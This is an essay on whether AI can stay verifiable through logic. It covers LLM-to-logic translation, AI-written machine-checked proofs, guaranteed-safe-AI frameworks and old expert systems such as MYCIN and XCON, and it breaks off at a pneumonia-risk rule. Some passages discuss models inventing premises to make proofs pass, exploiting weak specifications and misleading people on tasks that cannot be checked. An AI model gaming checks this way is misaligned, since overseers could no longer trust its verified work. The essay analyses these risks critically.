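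The solver can't correct a bad translation. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes models that leave out "for every", invent a premise, or write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, two words the solver treats as unrelated. This last mistake would be dangerous in the drug program. Suppose the model writes HighCreatinine in Rule 3 but CreatinineHigh(Smith) for the laboratory report. The engine won't derive that Smith has kidney disease, so it will find nothing that forbids drug A and recommend it.

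Early attempts to have language models translate ordinary language into logic were poor. Lenat and Marcus gave GPT-3 a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date, and asked it to translate the question into Cyc's language. Cyc's team was amazed at first, then noticed that in GPT-3's version the date was touching the object. Models have improved greatly since then, and some tests may have underrated them. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) finds faults in the method of two standard test sets that may have led researchers to misjudge how well models understand logic.

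Texts leave much of their meaning unstated, and this harder problem remains even with better models. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared language models with solvers on legal reasoning. The models were more accurate when they judged directly whether a statement followed from a contract, but they relied on assumptions that the contract didn't contain. When the translation into logic left out those assumptions, the solver often found that the statement did not follow. Explicitly telling the models to state the assumptions didn't solve the problem, because the translations were still incomplete or wrong. The paper calls translation the "primary bottleneck" in such systems.

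One of its examples is a clause that requires either party to return "any and all materials" on request. It is unclear whether that includes copies, or notes made from the materials. A lawyer will have a view, but whoever translates the clause has to decide what to write down. Cyc's staff faced the same difficulty.

A translator can also add information that the original lacks. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) builds on an earlier study of 604,000 mistaken translations by students, who confused "and" with "if … then" or swapped the order of terms. When a model translates several statements together, it can also fabricate, omit or contradict a premise. These errors matter most when the same model writes both the premises and the proof, because an extra premise can make the proof succeed. A proof checker will accept the result, since it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the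 premises.

When a model translates text into logic, its mistakes are in formulas that people can read, unlike a shortcut hidden in a network's weights. This advantage is greatest for texts that rarely change. A kidney specialist can check the translation of a hospital's drug guidelines once, and the program can use it for years. But if the model also translates doctors' notes, someone would have to check the facts for every patient.

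Leonelli proposes to automate part of this checking with a Bayesian network. In a claim for benefits, the language model would suggest values for variables such as income and residency, and the Bayesian network would calculate the result. If the values fit together badly, the model would have to reread the letter. A claimant could then challenge a particular value or link in the network. Leonelli says the step from language to variables is still unsolved. Consistency checks can catch a full-time job listed with no income, but they would probably miss an income of 1,500 that the model has misread as 1,800.

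### Do tool-using models settle the argument?

Gary Marcus thinks the industry has already adopted neurosymbolic AI without admitting it. In 2025 he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that two leading language models had proved the idea right by using symbolic tools such as code. Marra and colleagues agree that symbolic methods are now central to the best models. Solvers and proof checkers let the models solve problems they couldn't solve alone and provide feedback for training.

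Marcus was arguing for hybrids long before language models existed. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he recalls a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some new even numbers but always failed on odd ones, because even binary numbers end in 0 and the training examples therefore never included a final 1. A one-line program can copy any number. Today's networks are far more capable, but the experiment shows what Marcus thinks explicit rules add.

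Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view in an interview that Belle quotes in *On the relevance of logic for AI*. He pointed out that crows solve puzzles without storing and manipulating strings of symbols, so a network should be able to learn complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections. Belle replies that engineers didn't need feathers to build aeroplanes, and that people made calculators long before they knew much about neurons. This is a good answer to the claim that AI must work like a brain, but it doesn't show that a network can't learn to reason unaided, and the crow suggests that some networks can.

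Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, pointed out in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods which use more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. He told Nature in 2025 that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But most members of a leading AI society who answered a survey that year thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

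Both sides can claim tool-using models as a success. A model that writes a program and runs it is using explicit symbols, as Marcus says. But it learned to do this through training, and the software that runs the program contains no hand-written facts about kidneys or tyres. Sutton's lesson is mainly a warning against building in such facts. So these models are good evidence that symbolic tools are useful, but not that AI needs a knowledge base like Cyc.

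Tool-using models are even weaker evidence that transparency has returned. The digit program's answer always comes from the rule, but a tool-using model chooses whether to run a program, what the program should calculate and what to do with the result. People can read the program and check its output, but neither shows why the model chose that program or whether its final answer depends on the output.

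People can't infer much about a system's transparency from the word "neurosymbolic", because it covers so many designs. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies into five classes by how well people could understand the systems. They put 74 in the lowest class, where neither the decisions nor the link between network and logic is readable, and 110 in the next, where both are only partly readable. The other seven fell into the top three classes. Some methods use rules only to train the network, so there are no rules to consult when the system later makes a decision.

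Even when the rules remain in use, a proof about one part of a system may not hold for the whole. Marra and colleagues consider it an open problem when guarantees about networks, symbolic tools and the surrounding software extend to the complete system. For example, engineers might prove that a solver never makes an invalid inference, but the model that calls it could still give it the wrong question.

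## The case for proving what AI produces instead of how it thinks

A hospital could let an opaque language model recommend drugs, as long as each recommendation came with a formal proof, accepted by a proof checker, that it followed the hospital's rules. People who favour this approach think verifiability requires logic only when the output is checked. If they are right, AI could stop using logic to think and still produce work that people can verify.

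### How a proof checker works

The five-line derivation for Smith shows what a checker does. Line 5, Forbidden(Smith, A), cites line 4 and Rule 2. The checker substitutes Smith for x in Rule 2, which gives KidneyDisease(Smith) → Forbidden(Smith, A), and confirms that line 4 is KidneyDisease(Smith). If line 5 had named Jones instead, the checker would reject it. The checker needs no medical knowledge, and it doesn't have to search for useful steps because whoever wrote the proof has already chosen them.

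Finding a proof can take years of ingenuity, but checking one takes only this kind of matching, which a short program can do. Lean and Rocq, two widely used *proof assistants*, have far richer logics than the drug program but keep writing proofs separate from checking them. Large, complicated tools help people or AI models write proofs, and a small core called the *kernel* checks every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The kernel rejects the nonsense and the model tries again. Unless it has a bug, the kernel would also reject any invalid step from a model that was trying to deceive people.

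People can reduce that risk by verifying the checker too. Linux lets users load small programs into its core, but only if it can confirm that they are safe. Researchers have proposed an extension that would let users supply a proof that a program is safe when Linux can't confirm it alone. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for such proofs. Its developers proved in Lean that the checker is sound and that its running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the size of its input. They also found bugs in the checker that Keel is meant to replace. Claude and Gemini helped write the Lean proofs, but the developers didn't have to trust either model, because Lean checked the proofs. They do have to trust Lean's kernel, which is small enough for people to examine closely.

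A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns that Lean's kernel "only checks proofs, not statements". Suppose someone mistypes a limit, so that the specification forbids drug A only for patients whose creatinine is both above 2 and below 1. No such patient exists, so every program meets the specification, and the kernel will accept a proof that any given program does. People have to check the axioms as well as the statement, because an author could assume the theorem as an axiom and prove it in one line.

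### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case for this approach because its statement is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. Two months into an intensive review of his first version, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

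In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote it in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 18 years of full-time work, but nobody has to read it all, because Lean checked every step. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and another program confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a multi-year project to formalize the same theorem, said the proof rests on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

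People have divided the work the same way for new mathematics. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which a mathematician decided what to define and prove, and OpenAI's coding agent found the proofs. Readers can check those proofs without repeating the agent's search. *ProofVMM* (2026), on how to audit Lean proofs, cites a Lean verification of the Riemann hypothesis by the organizations behind Lean and Mathlib. It also cites an independent audit of a Lean codebase with 175,187 modules. The auditors reran the kernel and examined the statements, the two checks an outsider needs to do.

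These proofs make mathematics more verifiable without making it more transparent. A mathematician can be certain that a theorem is true without knowing why. Anthropic itself doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations written for people.

### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

Before AI could write such proofs, the best-known piece of verified software was probably seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of code per person-year of expert work, which is far too slow for most software.

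In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's partner was Theorem, a company that develops verification tools. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library vast numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes, and turned what each test looks for into a theorem:

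> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often exploit these errors. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to be true. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all.

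Claude proved the theorem for 239 test programs, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, could make a program write past the end of its memory buffer.

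The guarantee is narrow. It covers what each test program does, so code that no test reaches may still crash. Each program runs in a single thread and has a fixed amount of memory. The proofs concern code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most desktop computers. They also rely on a mathematical model of how RISC-V and Linux behave. Claude failed on some targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for those without proofs.

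The comparison with seL4 is also imperfect, because the seL4 proof established that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is much harder to prove than the absence of crashes. But other teams soon proved more ambitious things. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about an entire program running on x86. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had proved that the unmodified code of the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties its designers intended, including that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages.

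The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the properties and describe how the processor works. At ten seconds a line, someone could read the trusted part in about 72 hours, while the whole proof would take about nine years of full-time work. So far, neural networks have made ordinary software easier to verify, even though nobody can read the networks themselves. This counts against the view that AI simply lost its verifiability when it abandoned logic.

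### Correct by whose description?

A program that never crashes can still be wrong. A library for reading dates that swaps the day and the month can run forever without a memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs break implicit rules about how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no such bugs, someone must first state those rules.

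Sometimes this is easy. de Moura, who created Lean, describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean and proved this about the result:

```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for all data under 1 GB and every compression level
```

This specification is easy to understand, but it leaves out the purpose of the program. If compress and decompress both returned the data unchanged, they would meet the specification without saving any space. The AI's version also had to pass zlib's ordinary tests, which would presumably expose a program that compressed nothing. So tests can catch some mistakes in a specification that a proof can't.

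David Dalrymple, a mathematician and programmer, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a trusted kernel that checks proofs is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove its code correct in all cases. He is right about the proof, but an AI can still exploit a poor specification. If the specification for a compressor only requires that decompression recover the original data, a compressor that does nothing meets it, and is much easier to write and verify than zlib. An honest programmer would never submit that compressor, but a system trained to satisfy the kernel with as little work as possible might, so people need better specifications for AI than they needed for each other.

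### From verified software to safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from programs to the behaviour of AI itself. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI to provably meet requirements they have set, and that nothing else can guarantee control. Even a superintelligent system can't do what is impossible, and people can check a proof without trusting the AI that found it. They propose hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs. They also hope that interpretability research can extract what a network has learned, so that AI can rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. Tegmark and his foundation have since worked on tools for verifying software such as Signal.

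*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is accurate.

Suppose an AI proposes to give a patient 400 mg of a drug every twelve hours for as long as an infection lasts. The hospital has a simple world model, in which each 400 mg dose raises the drug's concentration in the blood by 8 mg per litre, and the body clears at least half of the drug between doses. The safety specification is that the concentration must never exceed 20 mg per litre.

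Nobody can simulate every possible length of treatment. Instead, the AI supplies a single number, 16, and claims that the concentration will never exceed it. The verifier only has to check three things:

```
Start       0 ≤ 16               a new patient is below 16
Each dose   16 × 0.5 + 8 = 16    a patient at or below 16 stays there
Safety      16 ≤ 20              16 is within the limit
```

Together these checks prove that the schedule is safe for any number of doses. The peaks will be at most 8, 12, 14, 15 and so on, and these limits approach 16 without passing it. If the AI had supplied 14 instead, the second check would have given 14 × 0.5 + 8 = 15, and the verifier would have rejected 14 because 15 is larger.

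Engineers call such a number a *certificate*. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes more elaborate certificates for systems like a power grid controlled by a neural network. Proving directly that the controller keeps the grid stable may be infeasible, but a second network can sometimes learn a mathematical function whose existence implies stability. This function is difficult to find but much easier to check.

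### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas like power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked for these guarantees.

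The plan has changed substantially since then. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its funding for specialized AI systems, because general-purpose models were learning the necessary skills on their own, and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects that share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

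Outside cybersecurity, ARIA has so far highlighted mostly preparatory results. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply process, and is now working with companies on applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the framework a failure. But ARIA moved away from physical systems and towards software, where AI-written proofs were already succeeding, before showing that the framework works on physical systems.

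### The patient who doesn't fit the model

If the frail patient with normal creatinine and failing kidneys clears only a quarter of the drug between doses, the peaks are 8, 14, 18.5 and 21.9 mg per litre, and the fourth peak exceeds the safe limit. The certificate is still valid because it covers only patients who clear at least half.

This is the central objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it, and Dickson expects such models to give only rough approximations over short periods. The threats that worry people most are also the hardest to model. For example, people could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. To prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a model of how any possible sequence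 could affect a human body, and biologists have nothing close to that. Even with a perfect model, the proof would require a complete measurement of the body's state, which is impractical.

Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help enough before it was too late. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against pessimism about how much work proofs take, but they do little to answer this objection. They concern mathematics and computers, which follow exact rules because people designed them to. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction should do, but there is no such specification for a kidney. AI may well produce better models of biology, but people will have to test those models in clinical trials, which are slower than proof searches.

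Proponents can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything to be useful. Marra and colleagues list three alternatives when a full proof is out of reach: a bound on the probability of failure, a proof about one component, and a guarantee that holds only under stated conditions. The hospital could use any of these:

- It could give the drug only to patients whose clearance it has measured. The proof would then cover fewer people but rest on better evidence.
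- It could assume that every patient clears at least a quarter of the drug. The largest safe dose would then fall from 500 mg to 250 mg, which might be too little to cure some infections.
- It could estimate that one patient in 200 clears less than half, and claim that at most 0.5 per cent of patients will exceed the limit. The arithmetic is certain, but the estimate comes from data and may be wrong for a hospital with older patients.

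A fourth possibility is to keep checking the model against the world, which Ammann's plan includes. The hospital's model implies that the concentration after the second dose is at most 12, but the frail patient's would be 14. A blood test would show that the model was wrong two doses before the concentration became dangerous, even if nobody knew why. I think this is the most convincing reply for medicine and engineering, where danger often builds up slowly enough for someone to stop it. It is less reassuring about an AI that could cause irreversible harm in one step.

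### Guards instead of guarantees

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". They study systems like aircraft controls, where engineers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone can't establish that rate, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion tests in a row without a failure. Engineers therefore rely on understanding almost completely how a system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks at present.

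Their alternative is to trust the network as little as possible and add simpler systems that monitor what it does. Like the proponents of proof, they don't want safety to depend on the network's reasoning. But they expect some protections to fail, so they want several different ones. Perception is the hardest part, because a system that monitors a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, and that usually requires another neural network.

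They also point out that many disasters happen even when every component meets its requirements. Engineers often draw the boundary of a system around the machine and overlook the people and institutions around it. With this in mind, other researchers examined an AI system for monitoring prescription drugs and found hazards that nobody had recognized. The dosing schedule could fail in a similar way if nurses stopped looking for side effects because they had heard the doses were mathematically safe.

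Narrow proofs can still be valuable inside a larger system that nobody can verify. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified software components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The proofs made the helicopter much harder to hack, though they didn't show that it would fly safely.

### Who writes the specification?

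As proofs become easier to produce, specifications account for more of the remaining work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say this doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the compression example supports them.

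AI can help with specifications too. Ammann wants tools that search for surprising cases a specification allows and show them to people. A doctor who hadn't thought to write a rule about muscle mass might notice the problem at once if a tool showed that the specification allowed drug A for a frail patient with normal creatinine. In *AlphaProof Code*, an AI agent drafts the specifications under human guidance, and other agents start from the approved version. People still have to recognize bad specifications, but that is often easier than writing good ones.

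For some tasks, people can write one specification and use it many times. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translating code from Rocq to Lean. A good translation always has to preserve the code's meaning, so people can define that requirement once and let a program generate the details for each new case. Theorem reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification. The same method wouldn't work for a hospital's rules, because they differ for every drug.

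Better tools also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. If a higher dose cures more infections but harms one patient in 200, someone has to decide whether to use it, and patients and doctors may disagree. ARIA funds research on how groups could settle such questions. A specification at least makes the accepted level of risk explicit, so the people it affects can object to it.

### Work with no checkable answer

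Much of what people ask of AI has no formal specification. A doctor might want a summary of a patient's history, advice on how to break bad news, or an opinion on which research to fund. A program could check that the summary mentions every drug on the patient's record, but not that it emphasizes what matters. It also couldn't check whether a persuasive argument leaves the reader better informed. An AI could deliberately mislead people in this kind of work even if every program it wrote came with a valid proof.

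Proponents could reply that society should use the most powerful AI only for tasks whose results people can check. A system confined to proving theorems and writing verified software would still be extremely useful, and it would have fewer ways to influence people. But companies would have to adopt this restriction as a policy, which proofs cannot ensure. General-purpose chatbots are already on sale, and one of ARIA's two reasons for changing course was that agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

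## Could people understand and correct symbolic systems?

Supporters of symbolic AI say that people could understand its programs and correct mistakes in them. MYCIN, the expert system for infections, is a fair test of this, because its builders at Stanford wanted doctors to be able to see how it made every decision.

### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It looked for rules with conclusions about that goal, then used other rules or asked the doctor to try to determine whether each rule's conditions were met. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN stored these steps in a tree, including the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and the condition that stopped each failed rule. Doctors could use the command WHY to go up the tree from a question to the rule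 that needed the answer, and HOW to go down from a conclusion to the rules and answers that supported it.

In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints Rule 37, which in shortened form is:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative                 established
      and it is rod-shaped                          established
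      and it can grow with or without oxygen        established
      and the patient did not catch it in hospital  not yet known
THEN  it belongs to the enterobacteriaceae (0.8)
```

The 0.8 is a *certainty factor*, which indicates how strongly the rule supports its conclusion. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN's reply is that the organism's family is needed to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW to ask about the oxygen condition, and MYCIN cites another rule, number 27. For the gram stain, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

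MYCIN could explain its conclusions because its builders made every rule from about 60 building blocks, each with an English template. The templates supplied the explanation for each new rule, so nobody had to write one separately or update it when the rule changed. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the conditions that had blocked the relevant rules. People could therefore trace its results through the steps the program had actually taken.

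Scott and colleagues cautioned, though, that printing the rules is a good enough explanation only if the rules adequately show why the program acted. William Clancey, one of the team, later found that they often didn't.

### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's simplest rules was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls puzzling over it soon after he joined the project in 1975. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

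MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children because growing bones absorb the drug, which can permanently blacken a child's teeth. Doctors who know this reason also know when to break the rule. They may accept the black teeth if the infection might kill the child and tetracycline is the best treatment. MYCIN had no information about teeth, so a user who typed WHY could never get the reason for the rule.

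Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In an article from 1983, reprinted in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he showed that the rules left out both the medical reasons behind them and the strategy for using them. Rule 535 is a good example:

```
IF    the infection is meningitis
      and there is only circumstantial evidence
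      and the meningitis is bacterial
      and the patient is older than 17
      and the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the cause may be diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

In logic, the order of these conditions makes no difference, but in MYCIN the first three made the program establish what kind of infection the patient had before it considered particular bacteria. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. If someone swapped the last two conditions, the program would reach the same conclusions but might ask that question. A reader could easily mistake the age condition for a medical finding that alcohol doesn't raise the risk for a 16-year-old.

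Only the last condition expresses the rule's medical point. The rule omits the reason for that condition, which is that alcoholics are more likely to inhale bacteria from the mouth and throat into their lungs and are less able to fight off infection.

The numbers were also easy to misread as probabilities. Certainty factors, such as the 0.2 for E. coli, generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A doctor who changed the 0.2 to match new infection statistics might unintentionally make MYCIN less cautious about a dangerous organism.

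Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543, and rules were numbered only by the order in which people had entered them. In other places the order followed a sensible plan, from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to particular bacteria. But nobody had written this plan down, and the knowledge base lacked even the fact that E. coli is a bacterium. Clancey had to reconstruct the plan by drawing diagrams of how the rules led to one another.

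These gaps made the rules harder to correct. Clancey and his colleagues spent many hours with the people who wrote the rules, working out what the rules were for, so that they could reorganize them in a new system called NEOMYCIN. Clancey thought that a doctor new to MYCIN would struggle to change its rule about protein in the spinal fluid, a table of five protein ranges with certainty factors for several kinds of meningitis. The expert behind the rule could easily explain that low protein suggests a virus and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis, but the table didn't include that summary.

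Including the reasons for MYCIN's rules would have been difficult. When the team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Adding the reasons as extra steps might also have made MYCIN worse at diagnosis, because doctors usually can't observe steps such as how a bacterium entered the body and tend to infer them after making the diagnosis. The short rules that work best for diagnosis may therefore not be the best ones for explaining a disease.

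People could trace MYCIN's results and see what a rule told the program to do, but they didn't necessarily understand the reason for the rule or what would happen if they changed it. By 1993, Clancey had concluded that no program is a "glass box" in itself, because whether people can understand it depends on what they already know and do. A pediatrician may recognize the reason for the tetracycline rule at once, while the programmer who maintains it may not.

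Still, Clancey could ask a doctor the reason for the tetracycline rule and learn that the drug can stain children's developing teeth. Nobody could get such an explanation for a single weight in a neural network.

### A program that kept its reasons

William Swartout tried to solve this problem by recording the reasons while the program was being written. His test case was a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. An early version generated explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had set "the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67" and added myxedema to a list. This was accurate, but the explanation didn't make clear that the program was lowering the dose, and it didn't include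 the reason.

In informal trials in 1979, medical students and junior doctors asked questions that such explanations couldn't answer. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such programs to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had used medical reasons to write the program but left them out because it ran well without them.

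XPLAIN was a program that wrote the digitalis program and kept a record of how it did so. It started from a model of what causes what in the body and a set of general principles for treatment. To write the part that deals with calcium, it worked roughly as follows:

1. The goal is to avoid poisoning the patient with digitalis.
2. A general principle applies to any drug: if something else about the patient adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, give less of it.
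3. According to the model, digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a deadly disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium has the same effect.
4. XPLAIN therefore writes code that checks the patient's calcium and reduces the dose if it is high.

When a doctor asked why the program needed the calcium level, it could give the causes from step 3. It could also show its arithmetic. In one example, a calcium level of 13 was above the limit of 11, so the program multiplied the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

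Writing down the reasons exposed a mistake in the old program, which had treated myxedema in the same way as high calcium. The principle in step 2 requires the two effects to add together, and myxedema didn't fit. Swartout returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it. The program should have changed its estimate of how fast the drug leaves the body. The old code was readable, but this error was found only when someone had to state why the dose should be lower. I think this is some of the best evidence that explicit knowledge helps people correct a system, and it also shows that readable instructions are not enough.

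XPLAIN was a prototype that covered major parts of the digitalis program. It could justify lowering the dose but not the figure of 0.8, because a person had to supply such numbers. It also couldn't clear up misunderstandings about its questions. During the trials, one user hesitated over whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", because it was abnormal but not changing. The program might also recommend giving a dose at two in the morning without mentioning that a few hours' difference hardly mattered.

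Swartout considered the alternative of working out the reasons behind a program's code after it was finished. He thought this would be harder, because it would require the same medical knowledge and the same code might fit several reasons. His approach therefore worked best for people willing to plan for explanations from the start.

### Changing half the rules every year

MYCIN and the digitalis program were small. The largest test of whether people could maintain explicit rules came from industry. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in so many combinations that customers often ordered incompatible parts or left out parts they needed. XCON, an expert system developed by John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, checked the orders, added missing parts, and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets.

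Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how Digital took over maintenance of XCON, which the university delivered in 1980 with about 750 rules. Digital gave it to a group of mostly engineers without AI expertise, none of whom knew the language its rules were written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. To avoid repeating the experience, Digital set up a training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

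This falls far short of McCarthy's hope for programs that anyone could improve just by telling them things. The engineers knew a lot about computers, which the rules were about, but they still had to learn how the rules worked together.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway 1987) reports that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) considers the effort needed to keep XCON's rules current, consistent and valid to be their most serious drawback.

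The number of rules understates the difficulty, because a new rule can affect what existing rules do. When the rule base grew about eightfold, from 750 to 6,200 rules, the number of possible pairs grew about 68-fold, from about 281,000 to more than 19 million. The rules in most pairs don't interact, and programs can find some of the conflicts automatically. But an engineer who changes a rule still has to know which of the other 6,199 might interact with it.

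However, much of this work was needed because the products kept changing. Digital estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge in XCON changed each year, so any system for the same job would have needed constant updating. Keeping such a large program working through these changes is good evidence that trained staff could correct a large symbolic system, but it does not show that the work was easy or that ordinary users could do it. People could still read each of XCON's rules, but the effects of changing them became harder to predict.

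### A foot in the pelvis

Explicit statements can also have consequences that the people who wrote them never notice. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that hospitals use to record diagnoses, has hundreds of thousands of terms. Many are defined in a formal logic, and a program uses the definitions to work out which terms fall under which others. *Getting the Foot out of the Pelvis* (Rector, Brandt and Schneider, 2011) reports serious mistakes in what followed from the definitions, including one that placed the foot in the pelvis.

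A simplified example shows how reasonable statements can put a foot in the pelvis:

```
1   The arteries of the foot are branches of the leg's main artery.
2   The leg's main artery is a branch of an artery in the pelvis.
3   A branch of an artery is part of that artery.
4   Part of something in the pelvis is in the pelvis.
5   The arteries of the foot are in the pelvis.    from 1, 2, 3 and 4
```

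A doctor who read the first four lines separately might accept them all. The mistake is in line 3, because a branch can continue far beyond the end of the artery it came from. A hospital that used these statements to search for patients with pelvic disorders would also find patients with injured arteries in their feet.

The logic makes the error easier to correct, because someone who notices line 5 can trace it back and repair line 3. But someone has to notice it first, and nobody can read every conclusion that follows from hundreds of thousands of definitions. People therefore can't predict the system's behaviour, even though they can read its parts and trace its results. Unlike Cyc, SNOMED CT was open enough for outside researchers to find such mistakes and show where they came from.

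### The rule about asthma

The strongest evidence for readable rules comes from a study of pneumonia patients. *An Evaluation of Machine-Learning Methods for Predicting Pneumonia Mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 patients to compare ways of predicting which patients would die. Hospitals could use such predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

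Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell what happened next. The most accurate models were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network gave the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, managed 77 per cent. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced this one:

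```
HasAsthma(x) → LowerRisk(x)
```

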